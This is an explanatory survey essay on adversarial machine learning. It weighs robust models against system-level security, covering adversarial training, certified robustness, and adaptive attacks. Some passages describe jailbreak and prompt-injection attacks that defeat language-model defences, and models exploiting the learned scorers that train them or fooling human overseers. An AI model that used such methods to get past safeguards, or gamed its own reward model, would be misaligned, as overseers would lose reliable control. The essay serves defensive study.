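# Can machine learning models be made secure against attack without securing the systems around them?

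## What it means to secure a model and to secure a system

A machine learning model is a program that a computer fits to examples, rather than one whose rules a programmer writes by hand. Companies use such models to filter mail, detect malicious software and recognise faces, and in each case somebody may gain from a wrong answer. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on models and defences against them, and much of the research is on building models that are harder to fool. Computer security engineers usually start instead by assuming that some parts of any product will fail, and arrange the rest so that the failure does little harm.

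Suppose the service runs a text classifier, a model that scores each message by its words and labels it spam or legitimate. A spammer misspells words typical of spam and adds words common in honest mail, and the model labels the message legitimate. Other checks may still block it. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes some that mail filters have used: hand-written rules, signatures of known spam images, and software that extracts the text from pictures. If one of these catches the message, the user never sees it, even though the attack on the model succeeded.

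The reverse can happen too. In 2005 spammers began putting their advertisements in attached images, where a text classifier could not read them. Such a classifier could correctly label every word it received, and the advertisement would still get through.

Model robustness and system security are therefore different properties. Model robustness is how reliably a model gives correct outputs when an attacker alters its inputs within stated limits. System security is whether the whole product, including the people, software and rules around the model, prevents the harm its owner wants prevented. A breach is a failure of system security, whether or not the model made an error.

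*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on deployed systems with millions of users, carried out with full access to the code and the models. The weaknesses often lay in the program logic that combined the outputs of several models. Sometimes one model failed to stop an invalid input, and the models after it processed data outside the range they could handle. More accurate components would not have removed these faults. The account comes from one company's products, so it shows that such faults occur but not how common they are elsewhere.

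### Attackers and what they know

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker chooses in order to make a model give a wrong output, such as the spammer's padded message. The term originally had a narrower meaning, an image altered so slightly that a person sees no difference. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines adversarial examples by small changes to natural inputs. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a lecture on the state of the field, Goodfellow (2018) recalls coining the term and argues for the broad sense. One of his examples is an unaltered photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag, which a vision model tagged only as "material". In the broad sense, an input can be an adversarial example even if it fails to fool the model, which is why researchers can speak of a model's error rate on adversarial examples.

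A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues wrote one for spam as a game. The spammer gains when a spam message gets through, incurs a penalty for each feature of the message he changes, and leaves the message alone if the total penalty would exceed the gain. For example, he will not edit an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells the product.

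Researchers sort attacks by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, including its numerical parameters. Few real attackers know that much, but researchers assume it to test the worst case. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see some response, such as a label alone or a confidence score. Even so, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier, according to the attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Biggio and Roli also point out that every attacker knows something about the target. For example, anyone who attacks a malware detector knows what it is for and must have some idea which features of a program it examines.

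A transfer attack does not even require querying the target. The attacker builds adversarial examples against their own model and then uses them on the target, which works because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Goodfellow reproduces a 2016 experiment in which Liu and colleagues built adversarial images against four of five image-recognition networks and tried them on the fifth. The fifth network classified between 0 and 6 per cent of the images correctly, depending on which network was held out. Keeping a model secret is therefore a weak defence when the attacker can train or download a similar one.

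In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to beat it. If the attacker must commit first, the defender can train on the attacks and, in Goodfellow's judgement, usually wins. But if the defender commits first, the attacker can study the defence, which Goodfellow gives as the main reason the problem remained unsolved.

Testing a model only against attacks that are not adapted to it can be misleading, as a case from malware detection shows. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive evasion strategy succeeded on 0.025 per cent of the malicious files. They attributed this to the detector's nonlinearity. According to Biggio and Roli, however, the attack had in effect suited linear classifiers. Biggio and colleagues then designed an attack for nonlinear models, which follows the gradient (the direction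 in which the model's score changes fastest), and Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

This has happened often enough to change how the field judges defences. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, observed that other researchers quickly refute most papers that propose defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) documents attacks tailored to thirteen defences, each developed by first reading the original paper for reasons the defence might fail. Surviving only the attacks its inventors tried is very little evidence that a defence works, so the paper's standard is that a claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive test.

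### Robust accuracy

The usual score for model robustness is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after the worst permitted change to each. Let $f$ be the model, let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the test inputs with correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and let $\Delta$ be the set of changes the attacker may make. Then

$$\text{robust accuracy}(f, \Delta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(x_i + \delta) = y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \in \Delta \,\big]$$

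where the bracketed term counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. One successful change is enough to lose the point for that input. If $\Delta$ contains only "no change", the formula gives ordinary accuracy. Enlarging $\Delta$ can only lower the score or leave it where it was, so a robust accuracy quoted without its $\Delta$ means nothing.

Researchers usually can't test every change in $\Delta$, so they work with bounds on robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (2020), a standard benchmark for image models, explains that running attacks gives an upper bound, because a better attack might find errors that the others missed. Certification, which proves mathematically that no permitted change alters the answer, gives a lower bound, often far below the true value.

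In a hypothetical test of 1,000 images, a model classifies 900 correctly when nobody interferes. An attack program finds a change that causes an error in 350 of those, and a proof shows that the model is robust on 400 of the rest. Its robust accuracy is therefore between 40 and 55 per cent. The 55 per cent figure is the optimistic one, and a stronger attack would lower it.

Even an exact robust accuracy score is a limited measure of security. It takes the worst case over changes to each test input but averages over the inputs, and an attacker may be able to choose his input. Goodfellow notes that one mistake may be all the attacker needs, because he can reuse the same successful input every time. If a spam filter has a robust accuracy of 99 per cent, a spammer who finds a message in the remaining 1 per cent can still send it to everyone.

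### Why small changes to pixels

Image researchers mostly take $\Delta$ to be a set of small changes in pixel values. The most common version lets the attacker alter every pixel, but none by more than a fixed amount $\varepsilon$:

$$\Delta_\varepsilon = \{\, \delta : |\delta_j| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every pixel } j \,\}$$

Mathematicians call this a bound in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Other norms measure the change differently. The $\ell_2$ norm, for instance, is the straight-line distance between two images, with each pixel as a coordinate.

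Part of the reason is historical. Christian Szegedy and colleagues wrote *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) to understand what image networks learn, not to assess a security product. They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter the network's answer. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's team expected the object or its background to change visibly. The changes were almost invisible, and this surprise focused attention on small changes.

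Goodfellow explains a further, practical reason for limiting how much an attack may alter a picture. To score a model's answer, the tester has to know the right one, and paying people to label every picture an attack program produces is slow and expensive. If the altered picture stays close enough to one that already has a label, the tester can reuse that label. On this reasoning, $\varepsilon$ should be as large as possible without changing what the picture shows, even if people can see the alteration. The rule also keeps the test fair, since a model shouldn't be marked wrong for recognizing that a picture now shows something else. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) gives the example of a stop sign with a yield symbol painted over it, which the model ought to report as a yield sign.

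The choice of norm also matters for labels, because a tester assumes that an image close to a labelled example shares its label. Goodfellow compared distances between images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Under $\ell_2$, a 4 was 2.83 from a 9 but 4.8 from a copy of itself with random noise added, so a tester using this norm would label the 9 as a 4 sooner than the noisy copy. Under $\ell_\infty$, the noisy copy was 0.3 away, closer than the nearest different digit at 0.76.

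This reasoning is sound for designing image experiments that are easy to run and repeat, but it doesn't address what an attacker wants. Goodfellow called these games tools for basic research, not models of real security scenarios. For malware, he would want a different set, made up of the transformations that preserve what a program does.

### From spam filters to neural networks and back

Adversarial machine learning is older than its best-known examples. Dalvi and colleagues studied evasion of spam filters in 2004, assuming that the spammer knows the filter completely. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and asked what a spammer could achieve using only queries to the filter. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues, who were attacking malware detectors, and Szegedy and colleagues, who were not considering attackers, independently found that gradients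 offer an efficient way to find inputs that fool neural networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that linear classifiers have the same weakness, but it was the image results that drew many researchers to the field. NIST counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024. Criticism from the security side came early. Biggio and Roli complained that the newcomers were rediscovering known results and wrongly treating small changes to the input as a requirement. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that the standard setup, in which an attacker makes small changes to an image's pixels, matched no specific security concern. Goodfellow co-wrote both that paper and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, so the criticism did not come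 only from outsiders.

### Three claims in dispute

People who disagree about robust models are often arguing about different claims. One is that model robustness is sufficient for security, another is that it is necessary, and a third is that researchers can define and measure it without specifying the system and its attacker.

A robust model does not guarantee a secure system, since image spam can get through a mail service even if its text classifier makes no mistakes. A more careful claim is that robustness is enough where the model's output alone decides what happens and the changes its threat model permits include everything the attacker might do, but these conditions are hard to meet. Evtimov and colleagues judged in 2020 that no known defence, broken or unbroken, gave guarantees against the attacks most likely to hit deployed systems, because real attackers seldom limit themselves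 to small changes in pixels. A defence could therefore fully meet its stated goal without stopping the likely attacks.

Whether a model must be robust depends on what else the product can check. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot consider a car whose model misreads an altered stop sign as a yield sign. They say the car could behave dangerously without failsafes, such as a map of known stop-sign locations. The map could prevent an accident even if the model is easily fooled, but only if the map is correct and the attacker cannot alter it by the same means. Some tasks have no equivalent check. If a message can be recognized as abusive only by its meaning, and only the model assesses meaning, other checks can do little to catch the model's mistakes.

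A middle position is that robustness may be unnecessary in principle but still worthwhile, because it raises the work factor, the effort an attacker must spend to succeed. Evtimov and colleagues take that idea from classical computer security, where engineers rarely hope to make a system impossible to attack and instead try to make attacking it take more effort than it is worth.

Definability is the least obvious of the three claims and probably the most important. Researchers who build robust models agree that a score needs a threat model. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) makes a precise definition of the permitted attacks the first step towards any guarantee. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) gives an example of an adequate statement: a white-box attacker who uses gradient-based and approximation-based methods,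 with changes smaller than 1.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm. That statement is definite enough for two laboratories to use it to compare two models, even though it doesn't mention a product or an attacker's motive.

Robust accuracy can therefore be measured in isolation, but it is an open question whether it indicates anything about security until somebody ties $\Delta$ to a real attacker. For the mail service, $\Delta$ would have to contain every message that still sells the product, and which messages those are depends on the product, the customers and what the spammer will spend. If $\Delta$ always depends on such facts, then sufficiency and necessity have no general answer either, and an engineer has to settle them for each product. If some sets of changes matter across many products, a laboratory could certify a model once and many buyers could rely on the result. The pixel sets were not designed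 for that purpose, and in 2018 Goodfellow counted a practical benchmark for more realistic scenarios among the best contributions anyone could make to the field.

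## The case for making the model itself robust

The case for making the model itself robust is that some products have only the model to rely on, and that in many others the safeguards around the model are themselves models. Hardly anyone claims that a robust model would make a whole product secure. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, by Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), sets an extremely demanding goal: systems that "never make confident mistakes". Goodfellow and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, were among the co-authors. The paper proposed a public contest in which attackers could submit any image that human judges unanimously agreed showed a bird or a bicycle. The model could abstain when unsure, but it had to label 80 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly, and one confident error would count as defeat. Research on small pixel changes is usually criticised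 on the grounds that real attackers don't limit themselves that way. That criticism doesn't apply to this goal, although the goal is difficult to reach.

### Models that make the security decision

A product needs a detector of fake images when nothing else in it can identify the fakes. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, considers an attacker who wants to damage a political cause. The attacker uploads many fakes from anonymous accounts, sees which ones pass, and circulates one of those. The detector's approval then makes the fake more believable than it would have been with no detector, so a fragile model can be worse than none. Goodfellow adds that cryptographic signatures on genuine pictures may prove more useful than detectors in the long run. Signatures could then provide the missing outside check, but a company that has to label pictures today still depends on its detector.

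His other example shows when robust accuracy is a sensible measure of security. A guard photographs each visitor to a building, and a face-recognition model decides whether the visitor is on the list of people with access. An intruder wears glasses with a pattern designed to fool the model. If the intruder has to test the glasses at the door, each failure may get him arrested, so a low error rate on such attacks is a deterrent. Most of that deterrent disappears if he can buy the same software and test the glasses at home. The error rate still matters because it is roughly the share of people who could get in with the right glasses. If that share is small, the organisation behind the attack will struggle to find a suitable recruit.

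Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, gave a commercial reason for making models robust. An article from the University of Edinburgh quotes him as saying that companies won't be able to use these models as widely as they would like "if it's trivial to make them do bad things". Some sceptics accept part of this. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that many threats do not justify the cost of robustness, but it also identifies cases where an organisation should worry enough to want robust models.

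### Models that anyone can download

A company that runs a language model on its own servers can filter requests, keep logs and close accounts. Once it publishes the model's weights (its numerical parameters), anyone can run the model without these controls. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) notes that users can trivially disable external safeguards such as content filters. Any remaining protection must be in the model itself. The report puts the best openly released models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so this applies to some very capable systems.

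This is, however, an argument for resistance to tampering rather than for robustness to adversarial examples in particular. Somebody who holds the weights can retrain the model until it does what he wants, so he doesn't need a clever input. The evidence on tamper resistance is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers filtered text about biological hazards out of the training data. The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as models protected by the baseline methods, which developers apply after the main training. Methods that try to remove knowledge from a finished model have done worse. Under outside testing, the best of them withstood only several hundred steps of hostile retraining.

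Robustness to hostile inputs matters when an honest business downloads a released model and offers it to strangers. The original developer cannot make that business add filters, but a model that resists hostile inputs would protect the business's customers even if it added none.

### Safeguards with the same weakness

AI safety researchers tend to start from a more general observation, in the words of *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, that "all contemporary machine learning systems are vulnerable to adversarial attack." The essay focuses on plans to control advanced AI by using one model to train or check another. Developers commonly train a language model against a second model that scores its answers in place of a human judge. Training then favours whatever earns a high score, including answers that exploit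 the scorer's errors. The scorer is therefore under attack even if nobody intends harm, and there may be no outside check, because developers built the scorer to replace the human judge. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) makes the same point about learned stand-ins for human values and about monitors that watch for destructive behaviour.

The essay accepts that people can correct the scorer during training, but warns that the main model may find new errors faster than people can fix them, or may learn to fool the people as well. Detectors that screen a language model's inputs and outputs face a similar problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) concludes that these detectors have the same weaknesses as any other neural network.

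Robustness to some kinds of attack probably won't arrive as a by-product of general progress, which is a reason to work on it directly. The game of Go is a good test, because the programs that play it far exceed human ability and were built to face opponents. The FAR.AI essay describes an attack on KataGo, one of the strongest of these programs. The attackers trained a rival with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97 per cent of their games. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) then tested three defences, and all of them failed against new rivals that took fairly few resources to train. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined whether models with more general ability also score better on robustness tests. They did on older tests, such as those that perturb text, but the correlation was low on tests with gradient-based attacks and with jailbreaks,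 in which users try to talk a model out of its restrictions.

The FAR.AI essay gives a subjective probability of 20 per cent that researchers work out how to make models robust before AI transforms society, 45 per cent that they do so afterwards and 35 per cent that they never do. Although its premise supports the case for robust models, the essay prefers methods of control that tolerate vulnerable ones, which is closer to the security engineers' view.

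A more modest argument is that a sturdier model makes every other part of the product easier to build. If a service receives 100,000 malicious messages a day, a classifier that stops half of them leaves 50,000 for human reviewers, while one that stops 90 per cent leaves 10,000. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, offer a theoretical counterpart. Cryptographers prove a large design secure by showing that anyone who broke it could also break one of its parts, which they have defined precisely and have good reason to trust. Villa and colleagues want similar proofs for AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions for a user, and they call the security of language models crucial to the security of the whole. Such a proof needs a part with a definite property, but they admit that nobody can define by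 algorithm what makes a language model's answer correct or useful, so their framework shows how a robust model would help a system designer more clearly than it shows how to build one.

### How adversarial training works

In ordinary training, a computer adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the average loss $L$, a number that measures how wrong the model is on each example. Adversarial training replaces each example's loss with the worst loss that any permitted change could cause:

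$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* made min-max optimization the standard formulation of robust training for neural networks. The attacker changes the input to maximize the model's loss, and the defender chooses the model's parameters to minimize that maximum loss.

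A linear classifier shows what the inner step does. Suppose the model multiplies each pixel value by a weight $w_j$, adds up the results, and answers "bird" if the total is positive. The worst change within $\varepsilon$ moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the total, so the total falls by $\varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|$. With 3,000 pixel values, weights of size 0.1 and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the total falls by 9, although each pixel moves by only 3 per cent of its range. Training on the worst case therefore favours models whose weights are small compared with the margin by which they get the answer right.

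Deep networks have no such formula, so the computer searches for a bad change. It takes a batch of labelled images and starts each one at a random point inside $\Delta$. It calculates which small adjustment to the pixels would raise the loss fastest, makes that adjustment, and moves the image back inside $\Delta$ if it has left. After several such steps, it updates the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels. It then repeats the process with the next batch, attacking the updated model. With ten attack steps per update, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

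The fresh attack is essential because, as Nasr and colleagues point out, models trained on a fixed collection of attacks, or on weak ones, quickly fail against an adaptive attacker. Only training that continually searches for new attacks has given image models meaningful robustness, and only against the kind of attack used in the search. Brown and colleagues observe that a model trained against small pixel changes may still fail on a slightly rotated picture. Rotations can be added to $\Delta$, but the FAR.AI essay cites evidence that increasing robustness to one kind of change can reduce robustness to another. The same procedure can train a classifier of program files, once somebody has specified which changes leave a program working.

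### What image models have achieved

Most other defences for image models have a poor record. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner circumvented defences that had seemed strong only because they obscured the gradients that attacks follow. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* showed in 2020 how to circumvent thirteen defences. The lecture *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* describes a defence, published at a leading security conference, that had 92 per cent accuracy on clean images. After a trivial change to the attack program, its accuracy under attack was 5 per cent.

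Adversarial training has held up much better, and its progress is measurable. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the 186 adversarially trained models that RobustBench had catalogued up to 2024. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the most robust model had a robust accuracy of 75.28 per cent. It classified 93.6 per cent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5 per cent for the best ordinary model. Results are lower on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, even though the permitted change is half as big. The highest result there is about 64 per cent, judging from Bunzel's chart.

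Bunzel mainly wanted to know how much accuracy on unaltered images a model loses when it is made robust. He compared each robust model with an ordinary one, and his fairest comparison uses only ordinary models with exactly the same architecture.

| Benchmark and permitted change | Robust models | Mean accuracy, unaltered images | Mean robust accuracy | Mean accuracy cost, same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
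| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

This loss of accuracy affects ordinary inputs whether or not anyone ever attacks the model. Bunzel suggests that a business might accept a loss of 2 points as an insurance premium but find a model unusable after losing 10. The loss could be worth accepting for the fake-image detector, but clearly isn't for a photo album that sorts holiday pictures.

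The scores are upper bounds on robustness, and they vary with the choice of attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested RobustBench models on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with two standard attack programs. One 2024 model scored 48.4 per cent under the first program and 42.4 per cent under the second. These scores are still an achievement, since an ordinary network would score close to zero. On CIFAR-10, after more than ten years of work, an attacker who stays within the benchmark's rules can defeat the best catalogued model on about one image in four.

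### What language models have achieved

Research on language models has repeated much of this history. Developers want to stop jailbreaks. They also want to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material the model reads so that it obeys the attacker instead of the user. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested twelve published defences. They kept each defence's original test where they could, but replaced its fixed list of attacks with attacks that adapted to the defence. These came from automated search and from a competition with over 500 human participants. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve.

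The results for defences that retrain the model matter most here. Against one of these, prompt injections had a reported success rate of 2 per cent on a standard test, and the adaptive attack raised this to 96 per cent. Another, designed to stop jailbreaks, failed every time. Both models were trained on prepared examples of attacks, the method that had already failed for images. Against defences that only add careful instructions to the model's input, the attack success rate rose from about 1 per cent to over 95 per cent. Human attackers did better than the programs. On a selected subset of the tests, automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

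Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to test whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it took. Their results therefore do not show that robustness work is useless to an owner who only wants to make attacks harder. Casper and colleagues report that developers' work on robustness has greatly increased the effort an attacker needs. But they also call adversarial training a "standard but flawed" defence for language models, and report that people and programs can consistently get round the safeguards of the leading systems. Entrants in one large competition produced over 60,000 successful exploits against 19 products.

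Tests that count only an attacker's first move can easily miss how a model fares against a persistent attacker. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which an attacking model sees how the target responded and changes its approach each round. When they counted only the first turn, between 0 and 1 per cent of attacks succeeded.

### Proof instead of testing

A proof that no attack exists would end the cycle of claimed and broken defences. One family of methods tracks every permitted alteration to the input through the network and calculates how far the output could change, but these methods need too much memory and computation for large networks. Randomised smoothing works with almost any model, because it only needs to give the model images and read the labels it returns.

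To classify an image, the operator makes many copies and adds random noise to every pixel of each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The base model labels all the copies, and the most common label becomes the answer. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the chance that the base model gives the winning label to a noisy copy, and let $p_B$ be an upper bound on the chance for the runner-up. The operator estimates both from the votes. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, give the best-performing form of the result, which they trace to work by Cohen and colleagues and others. The answer cannot change within an $\ell_2$ distance of

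$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Take $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) \approx -1.28$,

$$R \approx \frac{0.5}{2}\,(1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64$$

The guarantee holds because an attacker who moves the image by a distance $d$ moves the cloud of noisy copies by only $d/\sigma$ standard deviations, which limits how many votes can change. In the worst case, the winner's share falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$ and the runner-up's rises to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + d/\sigma)$. At $d = 0.5$, the vote is still about 61 to 39. At $d = 0.64$, it is tied, and the guarantee ends. More noise would give a larger radius for the same vote, but it also obscures the image, so the vote gets worse.

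The certificate guarantees that no attacker can change the smoothed model's answer by altering this image by less than 0.64 in $\ell_2$ distance. This guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty, because the operator estimates the probabilities from a sample. It does not cover larger changes or the base model used without the noise and the vote, and the certified answer may still be wrong.

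A distance of 0.64 is also small when spread across a whole image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the certificate covers a change of 0.64 to a single value. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and if the attacker changes them all equally, the certificate covers a change of only about 0.0017 to each. That is less than half of one of the 255 steps in which computers usually store brightness, whereas the ImageNet benchmark allows a change of four steps to each value. Accuracy also falls as the radius grows. The FAR.AI essay reports that DensePure, a leading certified method in 2022, could certify 77.8 per cent of ImageNet pictures at one radius but only 54.6 per cent at three times that radius.

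### Whether a certificate implies security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure and may even harm security. They note that a certificate measures the distance from an input to the nearest one that the model labels differently. Researchers often call this the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but that is true only if the model's label for the original input is correct, and outside the laboratory nobody has the correct label to compare it with.

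A wrong answer can therefore carry a certificate too, even if an attacker has already caused the error. Cullen and colleagues imagine a classifier that gives every image the same label with a fixed probability of 0.75. If the runner-up has the remaining 0.25 and $\sigma$ is 0.5, the formula certifies every image out to a radius of about 0.34, even though the classifier is useless. An operator cannot tell from a certificate alone whether somebody has tampered with an input.

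Their next premise is that the attacker can choose what kind of change to make. A certificate in one norm may give little protection in another, as with the 224-pixel image, and may not cover an ordinary rotation at all. They add that an attacker who sees a certificate can use it to rule out places to search. Their last premise is that owners who hear the word "guarantee" may decide they need no other protection, in which case certification produces what Cullen and colleagues call security theatre. They support this by analogy with differential privacy, a method of protecting personal data whose guarantees companies can use in advertising. This premise is plausible but is the least well supported step in the argument.

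Cullen and colleagues themselves state the best reply, that partial protection is still protection. They accept it but answer that the false confidence is likely to outweigh the benefit. That answer depends on the weak premise about people, and clear labelling might be enough to prevent false confidence. A certificate can also be useful without revealing which inputs are under attack. Suppose a smoothed model is both correct and certified at radius 0.64 on 60% of labelled test pictures. If the pictures it receives in use are similar, an attacker who starts from them and stays within that radius will fail on at least 60% of them, even though the operator can't tell which ones. The premise about wrong answers means the certificate can't serve as an alarm, but this guarantee about the overall error rate still holds.

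The guarantee depends on the attacker starting from typical pictures, which makes Goodfellow's point about reusing a single mistake hard to answer. He considers a model with an ordinary error rate of 2 per cent and an attacker who may submit 10,000 images. The attacker will find an unaltered picture that fools the model after 50 attempts on average, and resubmitting it makes the model wrong on about 99.5 per cent of the 10,000. Neither adversarial training nor a certificate helps, because the attacker hasn't altered anything, and adversarial training often makes ordinary errors slightly more common. To keep the model's errors on the attacker's images to 5 per cent, the ordinary error rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000, which Goodfellow thinks is unachievable for any fixed model on many tasks. He proposed models that change each time they run, so that a picture that fooled the model once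 may not fool it again. An owner could also limit how many pictures one person may submit, but that safeguard lies outside the model.

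## The case that most systems can manage without a robust model

Several groups of researchers argue that most products need only cheap measures that leave the model unchanged, such as a limit on how many pictures one person may submit. They also argue that a company paying for a robust model is often paying to stop an attack nobody would bother to make. They agree with robustness researchers that models are easy to fool, but disagree about how often an attacker would gain anything by it and about the cheapest way to stop an attack.

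### Easier ways to the same end

Gilmer and colleagues reviewed the threats that papers on robust models commonly cited in 2018, and asked whether an attacker with each goal would really choose to make tiny changes to a model's input. Usually the attacker had an easier option. Many papers described a vandal who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. The vandal could knock the sign over instead, which takes no expertise and works in any light and from any angle. Carmakers have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind also knocks them down.

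Some of the other threats fail because a person checks the model's work. If a driver alters his number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, a person will review the photograph. A clear spray that overexposes the plate would defeat the reviewer as well as the camera. A forger also gains little by making a cash machine misread the amount on a cheque, since a bank teller who compares the image with the amount paid will reverse the payment.

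Gilmer and colleagues found no real product whose attackers would be limited to undetectable changes. They did find real attackers whom the usual benchmarks ignore, such as people who illegally stream boxing matches and crop or re-film the picture to get past a copyright detector. Their viewers don't mind the obvious changes. To show how little the benchmarks cover, Gilmer and colleagues tested the best-defended model of handwritten digits at the time, which nobody had broken within its own limit of 0.3 per pixel. Its robust accuracy fell to zero when they changed only the background pixels, by as much as they liked. Drawing one line across the digit at a random angle also worked, after a median of six tries and with no knowledge of the model. This is evidence against one kind of robustness, but it doesn't show that a model robust to realistic changes would be useless, and Gilmer and colleagues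 wanted more research on such models.

*Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, a 2020 essay by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier on his site Schneier on Security, is about the ordinary software in which every model runs. Researchers had 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier classified as a gun from any angle. Schneier pointed out that a hacker who broke into the computer could swap the labels "turtle" and "gun" without the software detecting the change. A robust model would not prevent this, because it would still recognise the turtle and the software would then report a gun. Likewise, a thief who wants a copy of a model will find it easier to break into the computer that stores it than to reconstruct it from chosen queries.

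Schneier compares machine learning security with cryptography. Academics have broken many ciphers on paper, but attackers seldom use those results because the software, computers and people around a cipher are so much weaker. He expects attacks on machine learning to go the same way. The comparison is imperfect, as he partly acknowledges. Even a cipher that academics call broken is usually harder to beat than the computer it runs on, whereas he calls machine learning a "sloppy misunderstood mess". An attacker who sends a model a hostile input is also using the product in the normal way, which is safer than breaking into a network and may be easier to repeat against many targets. By Schneier's own account, the surrounding software becomes the weakest link only once the science of securing models has improved. The adaptive attacks of 2025, which beat most of the twelve language-model defences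 they were tried on, suggest that this improvement will take a while.

### Making an attack cost more than it earns

Evtimov and colleagues, who had full access to a deployed product, recommend starting with a threat model of the whole product, so that the engineers can decide where to focus their effort. They credit a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder with the principle of work factor, under which engineers should look for defences that require little work from the owner and a great deal from the attacker.

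One such defence is for a product to stop accepting inputs from anyone who has sent several bad ones. The team suggests this because they noticed, while attacking the product, that even an attacker with complete knowledge of the software and the model seldom succeeded at the first attempt.

Making repeated attempts expensive can deter an attacker even if the model stays the same, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each hostile input has a 2 per cent chance of success and trying is free. The attacker needs 50 attempts on average. Now suppose the product closes an account after five failures and a new account costs him $10. Each account gives him a chance of just under 10 per cent, so a success costs about $104 on average. If a success is worth $80 to him, he gives up, and the owner doesn't need a better model. If it is worth $150, he carries on. A model that halved his chance per attempt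 would raise the cost to about $204 and stop him, so in that case the owner needs both the account limit and the better model. If the attacker can reuse an input that worked, one success may be worth far more than $150.

How a product collects its inputs also affects how hard it is to attack. An attacker who can upload an image file controls every pixel. If the product takes the picture with its own camera, the attacker has to make a physical object or project an image, which takes expertise or equipment. If it uses a depth sensor, the object has to be one that is harder to make and easier to notice. In the team's tests on video, adversarial objects fooled the model in some frames but not others, so an answer that keeps changing may be a sign of attack.

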